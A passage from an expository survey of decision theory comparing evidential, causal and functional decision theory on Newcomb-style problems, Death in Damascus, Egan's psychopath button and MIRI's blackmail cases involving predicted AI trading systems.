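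He doubts that anyone could build such a predictor. Quantum physics makes it impossible to copy a brain's physical state perfectly, and a person's choice might depend on whether a stray memory came up or a pencil broke. A program on a digital computer is easy to copy exactly, but he regards that case as a different problem from the standard one about human beings.

Neal's variation with several simulations also bears on FDT. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, and the real and simulated participants each take one box independently with the same probability. The best probability is about 0.9998. The gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but Neal takes it to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are a single person who must always choose alike, since they can share a rule and still act differently.

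### An act in more than one place

When a predictor simulates a participant, the participant's choice happens twice, once in the predictor's computer and once in the room. This is a problem for any graph with a single choice node. Such a graph suits an agent who acts on the world from outside it, but an *embedded* agent is part of the world it reasons about, and the process that produces its choice may run in several places at once. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a causal model must specify how to measure and intervene on each variable. For an embedded agent, it may be unclear what setting "the choice" would involve.

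MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a prisoner's dilemma between twins who run on identical source code. Each twin does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Intervening on one twin's decision rule might mean changing what the code produces in that twin alone. The shared code is then a common cause of both twins' rules, the other twin is unaffected, and a twin who intervenes on her rule will defect. Or it might mean changing what the code produces wherever it runs. The other twin's rule then changes too, and a twin who intervenes on her rule will cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call the first reading *physical* and the second *logical*, and they identify FDT with the second.

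| | Sets or conditions on | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | the act, by conditioning | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | the act, by intervention | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | the rule, physically | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | the rule, logically | one box | one box | cooperate |

Someone could, in principle, test the physical reading by assigning rules to agents at random and recording what happened. No one knows how to do this for the logical reading. MacDermott and colleagues describe this as an epistemic problem for FDT, because we can often imagine what would follow if a piece of code gave a different output everywhere, but there is no formal account of how to learn such things from observation or experiment. They suggest that an updateless version of EDT, which conditions on the rule, might serve as a substitute,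 since it requires only correlations. It seems to differ from FDT mainly in cases such as the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

Focusing only on the act can also cause a problem when the participant sees what was predicted. Suppose the second transparent box is full exactly when the predictor expects her to take it alone, and she resolves to take it alone only if she sees it empty. Any prediction will then be wrong, so the story can't include both a reliable predictor and this participant. On a graph, the problem appears as a loop in which the prediction influences the act through what she sees and the act determines the prediction. The loop disappears if the prediction depends instead on her rule, for instance on what she *would* do on seeing a full box. A reliable predictor can then show its prediction even to a participant determined to defy it, because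 it hasn't predicted what she will end up doing.

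## Does it matter whether the predictor punishes or rewards?

If the penalty depends only on the prediction, evidential and causal decision theory must each treat a punishing predictor the same way as Newcomb's, because the two problems differ only in the zero point for the payoffs. Newcomb's predictor can at worst leave a box empty, while a punishing predictor could take money from people it expects to refuse a demand. Many people would find it harder to refuse that demand than to take the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, but neither theory can treat the two choices differently. Punishment does make a difference when the harm depends on whether the act matches the prediction. No act then dominates, and CDT's advice can change while the agent is still deliberating.

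### The penalty problem

Suppose an agent can comply with a demand at a cost of c, or refuse at no cost. A predictor has already forecast her choice. If it expected her to refuse, it arranged a penalty of L that nobody can now cancel; otherwise it arranged nothing. For example, the demand might be for $1,000 and the penalty a sealed order to her bank to pay out $1 million of her savings at midnight.

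| | Predictor expected compliance | Predictor expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | −c | −c − L |
| Refuse | 0 | −L |

Someone who complies pays c for certain and has a chance of 1 − R of suffering the penalty as well. Someone who refuses pays nothing but has a chance of R of suffering it. EDT therefore gives

V(comply) = −c − (1 − R) · L

V(refuse) = −R · L

and the evidential agent complies when

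c < (2R − 1) · L

She will therefore pay at most (2R − 1) · L. If L is $1 million, she will pay up to $200,000 when R = 0.6 and up to $800,000 when R = 0.9. If the demand is $1,000, she complies whenever R is above 1/2 + 1,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005, which was also the threshold for taking one box.

For CDT, let q be the agent's credence that the predictor expected her to refuse. Then

U(comply) = −c − q · L

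U(refuse) = −q · L

Refusing is better by c whatever the values of q and R. A causal agent refuses even when she is sure the penalty is coming, because paying the $1,000 wouldn't stop it.

As with the boxes, R has to measure how well the predictor tells people apart. An agent who hears that all past refusers lost their savings also needs to know what happened to the people who paid, because paying does no good if the predictor penalises everybody.

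### The same table as Newcomb's

Adding L + c to every entry in the table, with c = 1,000 and L = 1,000,000, gives:

| | Predictor expected compliance | Predictor expected refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Refuse | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

These are the payoffs in Newcomb's problem, with complying in place of taking one box and refusing in place of taking both. Adding 1,001,000 to every outcome can't change which act either theory recommends, because the weights in each act's expected utility add up to 1, so the value of every act also rises by 1,001,000. When R = 0.9, for instance, under EDT, complying has an expected utility of −101,000 and refusing −900,000 in the original table. In the new table, the values are 900,000 and 101,000, so the difference is still 799,000.

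We could also make the change with actual money. Suppose someone gives the agent $1,001,000 before she faces the demand, regardless of what she will do. Her possible final sums are then the same as those she could have won from the boxes. If she cares only about how much she has at the end, she has no reason to choose differently.

Losing a million dollars may hurt more than winning a million pleases. Both theories can account for this, but only through the utilities assigned to outcomes. Suppose every dollar lost counts double. Since the penalty table contains no gains, this doubles every entry in it, and EDT's threshold stays at 0.5005. The threshold could move if the dislike of losses weren't proportional to their size. CDT's advice would stay the same as long as the agent still preferred to keep the $1,000.

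If the penalty were death, an agent who would be punished either way might no longer prefer to refuse, since she couldn't use the money she saved. Refusing would then be better if the predictor expected compliance and no worse if it expected refusal. A causal agent would still refuse unless she was certain the penalty was coming, which would leave her indifferent. EDT's threshold for complying would fall slightly, to about 0.50025.

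So a person who takes both boxes from a very accurate predictor but gives in to its threats can't justify the combination by saying that one case involves a loss. Yudkowsky and Soares also treat reward and punishment alike. They think a problem is unfair if it rewards or punishes people for how they reach decisions, but not if it does so based on predictions of what they will do.

### How ordinary threats differ

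Most real threats work differently, because the punisher reacts to the act. Suppose a bus fare is $3, and one bus in ten has an inspector who fines anyone without a ticket $100. Travelling without a ticket can cause a fine, so a passenger would be wrong to reason that she will either be fined or not, and that she saves $3 either way by not buying a ticket. The student made the same mistake about her exam.

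CDT avoids the mistake by using states that she can't influence, which here are the presence and absence of an inspector. In Lewis's terms, these are her dependency hypotheses. A ticket costs $3 in both states. Travelling without one costs $100 if there is an inspector and nothing if there isn't, for an expected cost of $10. EDT gives the same figures, using the probability of a fine given each act, so both theories recommend buying a ticket.

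Now suppose the company dismisses its inspectors. Each night it studies passengers' past behaviour and selects people to charge $100 the next day. It selects one in ten of those who will travel without a ticket and none of those who will buy one. A passenger who follows EDT still buys a ticket, because the expected charge for travelling without one is $10 and a ticket is only $3. A passenger who follows CDT doesn't, because the company has already decided whether to charge her and a ticket would only add $3 to what she pays. The company could collect the same fines from the same number of people under both systems, but the passenger who follows CDT would buy a ticket only when there are inspectors.

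A punisher that makes predictions may still be making an ordinary threat. If it waits to see what the agent does before carrying out the penalty, refusing can cause the penalty, and CDT takes that into account. CDT also counts the effect of refusing today if it would lead the punisher to expect refusals next week. With blackmail, we also have to ask whether the predictor would have threatened someone it expected to refuse, and if the punisher doesn't exist yet, why it would bother to punish anyone.

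### Death in Damascus

In the penalty problem, the agent suffers L if the predictor expected her to refuse, whatever she does. Gibbard and Harper introduced a case in which the agent is harmed if the predictor correctly predicts either act. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man that he is coming for him tomorrow. The terrified man rides to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

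*Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces the story back through a 1933 play by Somerset Maugham to versions from the ninth century or earlier. Gibbard and Harper add an appointment book, which Death fills in weeks ahead using reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if he is in the city listed for him in the book, and he knows this.

Let survival have a utility of 100 and death a utility of 0, and let the book be right 90% of the time.

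| | Book names Damascus | Book names Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 100 | 0 |

Under EDT, each act has a value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10. Going to either city is strong evidence that Death will be there too, so the man has no reason to prefer one over the other.

Under CDT, the answer depends on what he expects to do. Let x be his credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the book names Aleppo is then 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.8x, and

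U(Aleppo) = 100 × (0.9 − 0.8x) = 90 − 80x

U(Damascus) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 10 + 80x

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Credence that the book names Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | CDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90 | 10 | go to Aleppo |
| 0.25 | 0.3 | 70 | 30 | go to Aleppo |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | either |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 30 | 70 | stay in Damascus |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10 | 90 | stay in Damascus |

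If he is sure he will be in one city, he should choose the other. The advice stops changing only when he thinks he is equally likely to end up in either city. Philosophers call a problem like this *unstable*. The penalty problem is stable, because a causal agent who becomes confident that she will refuse also becomes confident that she will be penalized, but still sees no benefit in complying.

The figure of 50 at the even split means that the man would have an even chance of surviving in either Aleppo or Damascus if something unconnected with the book's prediction sent him there. But his own chance of surviving is still 10%, since the book will probably match whatever he does.

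Instability doesn't require a punishment either. Armendt notes that the outcomes in such examples could be prizes or penalties, large or small. If a predictor had hidden a prize worth 100 in whichever city it expected the man to avoid, the table would be the same. If the prize were instead in the city where it expected him to go, CDT would reinforce whichever plan he was already leaning toward, because each city would look better the more he expected to choose it.

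The theories differ further if the ride to Aleppo lowers the value of going by 8. EDT then values going at 2 and staying at 10, so the man should stay. CDT still has a point of balance, at x = 0.45. At that point, he thinks the book is slightly more likely to name Damascus than Aleppo (0.54 to 0.46), which exactly offsets the burden of the ride. An evidentialist will find this odd, since the man has a 90% chance of dying in either city and could at least avoid the journey by staying. A causal theorist will reply that the 90% figure is how often people in his position die, whereas he needs to know whether leaving would save him.

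The disagreement is sharper if he can let a fair coin choose the city and the book can't predict how it lands. EDT strongly favours tossing the coin, because this raises his chance of survival from 10% to 50%. CDT values the toss at 50 whatever he believes, but it always values at least one of the cities at 50 or more. A causal agent might therefore toss the coin, but would never pay even a small fee to do so. Ahmed published a similar counterexample to CDT in 2014. *Cheating Death in Damascus* takes his example to show that the dependency hypotheses in CDT leave out too much, and uses this to argue for functional decision theory.

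This seems a more serious problem for CDT than the original story, in which the man had no good option to pass up. A causal theorist can rule out the coin by stipulation, as in Paul Weirich's version, where Death would know about the toss and find the man wherever he was. But this removes the problem only from that one story.

### Egan's button and the murder lesion

Andy Egan's *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007) describes cases where one act is risky and the other is safe. In the best known of them, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would prefer a world without psychopaths but would much rather live among them than die. He is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

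To see what each theory recommends, suppose the utilities are as follows:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that 90% of people who would press are psychopaths, compared with 2% of people who wouldn't, and that Paul starts with a credence of 0.01 that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.03. Under CDT, the expected value of pressing is about 7, so he should press. Under EDT, it is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−90) = −80, so he shouldn't.

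Paul's psychology takes the place of a prediction, since it is already fixed and is correlated with what he does. It also determines whether pressing the button would kill him, so the danger is a causal consequence of his act and CDT should be able to account for it. Egan thought it plainly irrational for Paul to press.

The *murder lesion* has the same structure. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. She is well trained and thinks she would probably hit him if she fired, but she doubts that she will fire. She also knows of a brain lesion that tends to cause both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it and miss. Egan gives hitting a utility of 10, missing −10 and not shooting 0. Mary initially thinks she probably lacks the lesion, so CDT recommends shooting. Egan objects that in cases like this CDT endorses an act that the agent confidently expects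 to cause the worse outcome.

*Egan and Agents* reports that informal polls of philosophers without training in decision theory strongly supported Egan's verdict on the button. It also uses Lewis's complaint about managing the news against CDT. Lewis compared the evidential agent to an ostrich, but Paul would also be like an ostrich if he ignored what pressing the button would tell him about his chances of surviving it.

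The paper's own solution is a modified form of EDT. The agent considers a fact that is correlated with her act but that her act can't influence, and asks whether EDT's advice would mislead her once that fact is held fixed. In a case like the smoking lesion it would, because abstaining doesn't prevent illness whether or not she has the lesion. In such cases the agent should pretend that the fact is equally likely given each act. The proposal is meant to give CDT's answers in Newcomb cases while keeping EDT's advice to Paul. It relies on a causal idea, which a committed evidentialist may not accept.

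Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases don't refute CDT unless Newcomb's problem already does. This concession is surprising from a defender of EDT, but it makes sense because a causal theorist who accepts two-boxing has already decided that the evidence an act provides about a settled fact is no reason for or against the act.

### Does the agent have to settle before acting?

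Causal theorists have mostly replied to Egan by considering how the agent's credences change as he deliberates. Once Paul is inclined to press, he has new evidence that he is a psychopath. When his credence that he will press rises above about 0.09, his credence that he is a psychopath rises above 0.1, and under CDT he should not press. But as he becomes confident that he won't press, he again thinks he is unlikely to be a psychopath, and pressing looks worthwhile.

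One response is to require that a choice be *ratifiable*, meaning that if the agent supposes she has decided on it, no alternative looks better to her. Jeffrey proposed a procedure of this kind, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that it can produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes. For a causal agent in the penalty problem, only refusing is ratifiable. In the Damascus case neither city is ratifiable, though William Harper showed in 1986 that a 50–50 mixture of them is. The requirement doesn't help in Egan's case, because neither pressing nor not pressing is ratifiable for Paul. If a rational act had to be ratifiable, the cautious choice of not pressing would be as irrational as pressing.

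Skyrms developed a theory of deliberation as a process that takes time. At each step the agent evaluates her options, changes her credence about what she will do, and updates her other beliefs to match. She becomes more confident that she will perform an act only if it looks better than her current expectation. Skyrms calls this seeking the good. When her options look equally good, she has no reason to change her mind and has reached an *equilibrium*.

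Suppose the man in Damascus starts with a credence of 0.2 in going to Aleppo. Going then looks better by 80 − 160 × 0.2 = 48. If he changes his credence by 0.005 for each unit of difference, it rises to 0.44, then 0.488, and on toward 0.5. If he changes it by 0.0125 per unit, it rises to 0.8, falls back to 0.2, and alternates forever. Armendt explains that a man who adjusted his credence continuously would be sure to reach equilibrium, and that one who adjusts it in steps can reach equilibrium by making the steps smaller as he goes.

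With more than two options, even the destination can depend on how the agent deliberates. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a choice among three boxes whose contents depend on an excellent predictor's forecast:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

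Someone who begins with equal credence in each prediction will favour red. If she becomes certain that she will take red, green looks better. Once she is certain of green, the transparent box looks better, and once she is certain of that, no other option looks better. But someone who changes her credences gradually could settle at two-thirds red and one-third green, where both boxes are worth £110. EDT recommends red without any such change in credences, because people who take the red box almost always find £120 in it.

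Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both think that the equilibrium determines what it is rational to do, but for different reasons. Arntzenius considers it awkward to describe an ideally rational person as passing through mistaken beliefs on the way to a decision. He holds that such a person is always in equilibrium and breaks the tie by performing a mixed act, whose probabilities are her credences in each option. Joyce thinks that nobody should act while relevant information is available for free. An agent's deliberation keeps providing such information until she reaches equilibrium, so she should wait until then and pick any of the options tied for best.

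Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement. On his view, CDT evaluates acts by the agent's *current* beliefs at every moment, so Mary should shoot if she has to act at once, but refrain if she has deliberated long enough to believe that she has the lesion. He argues that Egan took the advice that fit Mary's initial beliefs and mistakenly applied it after those beliefs had changed. He also suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from deliberating for one step and then stopping. After another step, Mary would conclude that someone who refrains probably aims well.

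Deliberation also takes time that an agent could usually use for something else, and Armendt thinks it can be rational to stop before reaching equilibrium. Skyrms had made the similar point that an agent's present evaluations are her best estimate of what she will think when she has to act. Finding the exact equilibrium is hard when the payoffs are uneven, so Armendt recommends letting an agent "just pick" once she sees that her reasoning is going in circles. He thinks Arntzenius and Joyce could accept this advice too, though Arntzenius, unlike Armendt and Joyce, counts it against an act if the agent can foresee regretting it.

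Armendt is right that CDT doesn't commit Mary to shooting once she expects to miss. His reply is less satisfying for Paul's case. At equilibrium, Paul thinks there is a 10% chance that he is a psychopath, so the 90% chance of gaining 10 balances the 10% chance of losing 90. If he just picks, he may pick pressing. But 90% of people who would press are psychopaths, so if he notices his choice before he presses, he has an excellent reason not to press. The advice to pick works only if he doesn't treat his picking as further evidence, even though the rest of his deliberation depended on treating his inclinations as evidence.

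Joyce has suggested that framing and loss aversion might explain why people think Paul and Mary should refrain. Armendt thinks this is possible but prefers his own explanation. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, considers how risk-averse agents deliberate, using Lara Buchak's theory, which departs from ordinary expected utility. Adopting that theory is a larger change than counting losses double, which would only alter the utilities.

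Other causal theorists accept more of the original verdict. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* uses the Two Button Defense case to argue that a causalist can reasonably follow CDT even with Egan's button. *Loopy Decisions* argues that CDT can avoid instability if combined with a natural constraint on what counts as an option. It also discusses newer rivals, which it calls Hindsight Decision Theory and attributes to Ralph Wedgwood, Gallow, Abelard Podgorski and David James Barnett. Supporters of these theories hope to avoid the difficulties of both EDT and CDT, but *Loopy Decisions* contends that Newcomb's problem counts against the theories as much as it does against EDT.

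## Should an agent pay a blackmailer who has predicted its answer?

Under EDT, it can be rational to pay a blackmailer even when the payment achieves nothing. When the payment prevents a real loss, paying is rational under both EDT and CDT, although a reliable refuser would never have faced the demand. Everyone faces the demand in the penalty problem, but a blackmailer can use a prediction to choose victims, so receiving a demand is evidence about the victim or the world. An agent may therefore do better by settling on a policy beforehand than by choosing the best act once the demand arrives.

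### Paying for good news

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a case called *Evidential Blackmail*. An AI system has become rich by trading shares. There are rumours about the chief executive of a company it has invested in, and the system has a credence of 0.4% that a scandal will force him to resign and cost it $150 million. A researcher with a reputation for honesty has the system's source code and can predict perfectly how it will respond to a message. She also finds out whether there is a scandal. She then demands $100 million from the system if either there is a scandal or the system will pay on receiving the demand, but not both. Her message explains this procedure but doesn't reveal which of the two is true. Later versions are called *XOR blackmail*, after the logical term "exclusive or".

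| | Scandal (0.4%) | No scandal (99.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| System would pay | no demand; loses $150 million | demand; loses $100 million |
| System would refuse | demand; loses $150 million | no demand; loses nothing |

Suppose the demand arrives. If the system pays, there is no scandal and it loses only the payment. If it refuses, there is a scandal. In millions of dollars, EDT gives

V(pay) = −100

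V(refuse) = −150

and the evidential agent pays.

For CDT, let q be the system's credence that there is a scandal, now that the demand has arrived. Paying can't prevent the scandal, so

U(pay) = −100 − 150q

U(refuse) = −150q

and the causal agent refuses. If it is sure that it will refuse, it takes the message as proof of a scandal, but it still sees no reason to lose another $100 million.

Before any message arrives, we can also compare a system that would pay with one that would refuse:

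Expected loss of a payer = 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2

Expected loss of a refuser = 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

Payers and refusers suffer scandals equally often, so payers lose more overall, by exactly the amount they pay the researcher. Among systems that receive the demand, payers lose less than refusers, but only because the researcher writes to payers when there is no scandal and to refusers when there is one.

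The message is an effect of both the scandal and the system's willingness to pay. These two are independent until the message arrives, but then each rules out the other. In Stern's example, smoking and the genetic condition became correlated in the same way once the woman knew that her baby would be underweight.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that although self-knowledge may help EDT in the smoking lesion problem, it doesn't help here, because an evidential agent that knew itself perfectly would still pay. They add that requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help either, since the agent pays even if it knows it will. Their argument assumes that the blackmailer predicts the act itself. If the blackmailer had only detected an inclination that the agent could also detect, the act would provide no further evidence, and EDT would allow the agent to refuse.

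They also criticize CDT's reasoning, though they agree with its answer. A causal agent that expects to refuse imagines that if it paid, it would still suffer the scandal, for a total loss of $250 million. This could happen only if the perfect predictor had made a mistake. Under functional decision theory, an agent facing a scandal instead imagines that if it were the kind of agent that pays, it would not have received the message.

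*New paper* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presents XOR blackmail as a failure of EDT alongside the failures of CDT. Another version replaces the scandal with a possible termite infestation that would cost $1,000,000, and the predictor asks for $1,000. Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *Termite dilemma*, objects to calling this blackmail in the usual sense because the predictor didn't put the termites there. He also notes that the letter gives a refuser a free warning, since a refuser receives it only if the building has termites.

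### Paying to avert a loss

Soares and Fallenstein's second case, *Counterfactual Blackmail*, involves a similar trading system and another researcher, who can predict it perfectly and has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the system can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million within that time. The researcher is very averse to risk and will release the virus only if quite sure that the system will pay. The system then receives a message with proof that the virus is out and a demand for the money.

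Once the system has read the message, CDT values paying at −$100 million and refusing at −$150 million, so the causal agent pays. EDT gives the same values if there is any chance that the researcher has misjudged a refuser. The system already knows that the virus is out, so its answer is no longer evidence about whether the researcher released it. Only the virus's activation is still uncertain, and the payment determines that.

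However, a system that would refuse loses nothing, because the researcher leaves it alone. Attacking it would cost the researcher $150 million and bring in nothing. If the chance of payment is r, the attack has an expected value of 100r − 150(1 − r) million dollars, so even a researcher who didn't mind risk would attack only if r were above 0.6.

| | Evidential Blackmail | Counterfactual Blackmail |
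|---|---|---|
| What paying $100 million achieves | nothing | prevents a loss of $150 million |
| EDT, on receiving the demand | pays | pays |
| CDT, on receiving the demand | refuses | pays |
| Payer's expected loss before any demand | $100.2 million | $100 million |
| Refuser's expected loss before any demand | $0.6 million | $0 |

The refuser does better in both cases, but a causal theorist can explain this only in the first case, where paying wastes money even once the demand has arrived. In the second, paying leaves the system $50 million better off than refusing would, so anyone who recommends refusal needs a reason to look beyond the consequences of the present act.

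### Would the agent rather not receive the message?

In Evidential Blackmail, before any message arrives, an EDT system that knows it would pay the blackmailer would spend up to $99.6 million on a filter that destroyed such messages without its knowledge. The filter would cut its expected loss from $100.2 million to $0.6 million. The filter has to destroy a message before the system learns of it, because EDT recommends paying once the system knows a message has arrived.

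A willingness to pay for ignorance looks irrational, since an agent can usually ignore information it doesn't need. Yudkowsky and Soares find it alarming that evidential agents can expect to suffer from learning more. But Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think that some examples are worse than others. In one of theirs, which closely resembles Skyrms's variant of Newcomb's problem, the participant pays only $1 not to learn what is in the opaque box. She does this to prevent a later choice that she expects to regret. They consider this troublesome for EDT, but less so than paying to avoid information that would not affect any later decision.

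In their main case, kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture John or release him unharmed. Before he finds out, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round a light flashes, red if he is to be tortured and green if he is to be released, but it shows the wrong colour 10% of the time. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

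Of 1,000 people in John's position, 500 will be tortured. If none of them pay, they see 1,000 red lights over the two rounds, and the people who will be tortured see 900 of these. If they all pay when they see red, those numbers rise to 1,090 and 945. So if John treats the light he sees as a typical one, his credence in torture is 0.9 conditional on not paying and about 0.867 conditional on paying. Paying makes red lights more common and each one weaker evidence of torture, so he should pay according to EDT, even though 500 people are tortured in either case.

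Some philosophers would dispute this use of the red lights, because John has lost his memory and doesn't know which round he is in. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin toss that determines which round has a bright light and which a dim one, so John never has the same experience twice. The probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.867. They think XOR blackmail also supports Lewis's charge that EDT recommends managing the news, but that John's case gives stronger support because it involves no exotic predictor and John tampers with the signal directly.

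The filter in Evidential Blackmail is easier to defend than John's dollar, since it saves the system a $100 million payment that it would otherwise almost certainly make. If EDT goes wrong there, it does so by paying once the message arrives, and an agent that expects to make that mistake is sensible to want a filter. A causal agent could similarly want to make itself unreachable in Counterfactual Blackmail, since a researcher who found out in time would have no reason to release the virus.

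### Binding oneself in advance

Instead of avoiding the message, the agent could bind itself to refuse to pay. In Evidential Blackmail, EDT would approve of spending up to $99.6 million on this before any message arrived. A causal agent needs no such commitment because it would refuse anyway. In Counterfactual Blackmail, an agent that follows either theory and expects to be attacked would spend up to $100 million to become an agent that refuses before the researcher examines its source code.

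For CDT, the commitment has to come early enough to influence the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein show this with *Retro Blackmail*, in which the researcher already has the system's original source code, but the system has a chance to modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and must predict, from the original code, whether the system will bind itself to refuse. If the researcher can foresee that it will, the system is safe.

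A causal agent won't bind itself at this stage. It reasons that the researcher is studying a copy of its old code and that nothing it does now can affect what that copy would do. If the copy wouldn't bind itself, the virus is coming, and a system that had bound itself would lose $150 million instead of $100 million. If the copy would bind itself, the virus isn't coming and the commitment is unnecessary. So the system doesn't bind itself, and the researcher, having predicted this, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a causal agent certain of being attacked would even pay $49 million to stop someone from binding it, because it expects the commitment to cost $50 million.

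An evidential agent seems to do better at this stage, because binding itself would be strong evidence that the researcher had predicted it would. But if it misses the chance to bind itself and the virus appears, it will pay, just as the causal agent would.

Soares and Fallenstein use this case against the idea that an intelligent system could safely start with CDT and repair its own reasoning. A CDT agent will modify itself to handle predictions it can still influence, but it remains vulnerable to anyone who already has its source code. They find the same pattern when a system is about to play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Before the copying, CDT recommends a modification that will make both copies cooperate. Afterwards, each copy regards the other as causally independent and sees no point in modifying itself, though its preferences haven't changed.

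### Choosing a policy

Commitments require foresight and often cost money. Soares and Fallenstein propose that an agent should act as it would have committed itself to act, whether or not it had the chance to commit. It should compare *policies*, rules for what to do after each possible observation, and follow the best one. In Counterfactual Blackmail, the policy of paying costs $100 million and the policy of refusing costs nothing, so the system refuses even after receiving the message.

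An agent that chooses among policies can always adopt the policy of choosing the best act given what it has observed, and usually that is the best policy. But an agent that always chooses the best act in this way can't imitate every policy. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing policies to David Gauthier's 1994 work and a 2004 paper by Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, and it became part of Wei Dai's updateless decision theory in 2009. Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory is similar. In Isaacs and Levinstein's summary, an agent should do what it would have wanted to bind itself to do at the beginning of its life, before anyone predicted anything.

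An EDT agent that evaluates policies this way refuses to pay in both main cases. A CDT agent does too, but one that chooses by policy still pays in Retro Blackmail, because its policy has no causal influence on the researcher's copy of its old code.

In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares answers a correspondent's questions about this kind of reasoning. The title's idea is clearest in the table for Evidential Blackmail. Given a perfect predictor, a payer can only be in the two cells of the top row, and a refuser can only be in the two cells of the bottom row. Refusing makes it impossible for the system to receive the demand without a scandal, but it doesn't make a scandal any more likely.

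The obvious objection to choosing by policy is that it can require an agent to take a loss for no benefit. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a system that has received the message knows that the virus is out, so refusing can no longer prevent the attack and will cost it $50 million more than paying. On this view, the system has no reason to care about a world in which the researcher left it alone.

If the predictor is perfect, a refuser never has to make this sacrifice. If it can err, some refusers will have to, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that those agents should still refuse. They argue that if it is rational to commit to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had committed to it. Some causal theorists reject this inference. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Simon Burgess and Joyce accept that it can be rational to bind oneself to an act that will be irrational when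 the time comes. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that an agent capable of *resolute choice*, which means keeping to a plan because one has adopted it, needs no separate commitment.

The causal theorists are right that the advantages of being a refuser don't by themselves show that refusing is the better act after an attack. But an agent that privately intends to reconsider if attacked doesn't get those advantages, because a competent predictor would recognise it as a payer. Someone who accepts Burgess and Joyce's view must therefore expect to pay whenever they had no chance to commit in time, and must regard this as bad luck rather than a fault in the theory.

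If the predictor works by simulating its victim, both theories might recommend refusal without evaluating policies. Treutlein (2017) argues in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail* that an agent's reasoning becomes more updateless when it doesn't know whether it is the simulation, as in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose a causal agent in Counterfactual Blackmail cares about the real system's money and has a credence of 0.5 that it is a simulation. If it is real, refusing costs $50 million. If it is the simulation, refusing prevents the attack and saves the real system the $100 million it would have paid. The expected gain from refusing is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25 million.

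The same uncertainty can change EDT's answer in Evidential Blackmail. Suppose the researcher always runs one simulation in which the system reads the demand. For every 1,000 systems that would refuse, there are 1,000 simulated readings and four real ones. Only eight of these 1,004 readings, four simulated and four real, occur where there is a scandal. If the system treats its own reading as typical, its expected loss is about $1.2 million if it refuses and about $100.1 million if it pays, so EDT recommends refusing. Like the calculation for John, this result depends on a disputed view about how an agent should reason when it doesn't know which of several situations it is in.

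### Options that a perfect predictor rules out

A conditional probability P(X | Y) is undefined when Y has probability zero, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. Soares and Fallenstein raise this as a general problem for EDT. A deterministic agent with a sufficiently accurate description of itself assigns probability zero to every act it won't perform. Yudkowsky and Soares adopt the convention that an evidential agent doesn't consider such acts.

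A perfect predictor doesn't cause this problem in Evidential Blackmail. As long as the agent is unsure about both the scandal and its own answer, it can suppose that it has received the message and will either pay or refuse. Both suppositions are consistent with perfect prediction.

In Counterfactual Blackmail, however, a perfect predictor never releases the virus against a refuser. Once the system knows that the virus is out, refusing has probability zero, so EDT can't assign it a value. Under the convention, the system pays because no other option remains. CDT can still evaluate refusing by intervention, but this again means imagining that a perfect predictor has erred. If the predictor has even a tiny chance of error, EDT can compare the options as before and favours paying by $50 million.

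An evidential agent in Evidential Blackmail also refuses if it is already certain that it will, because it then can't condition on paying. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this adequately defends EDT. They argue that someone would first have to work out the right answer and then convince the agent that it was going to choose that answer. They cite Joyce's argument that a theory needing such help can't be the correct theory of rational choice.

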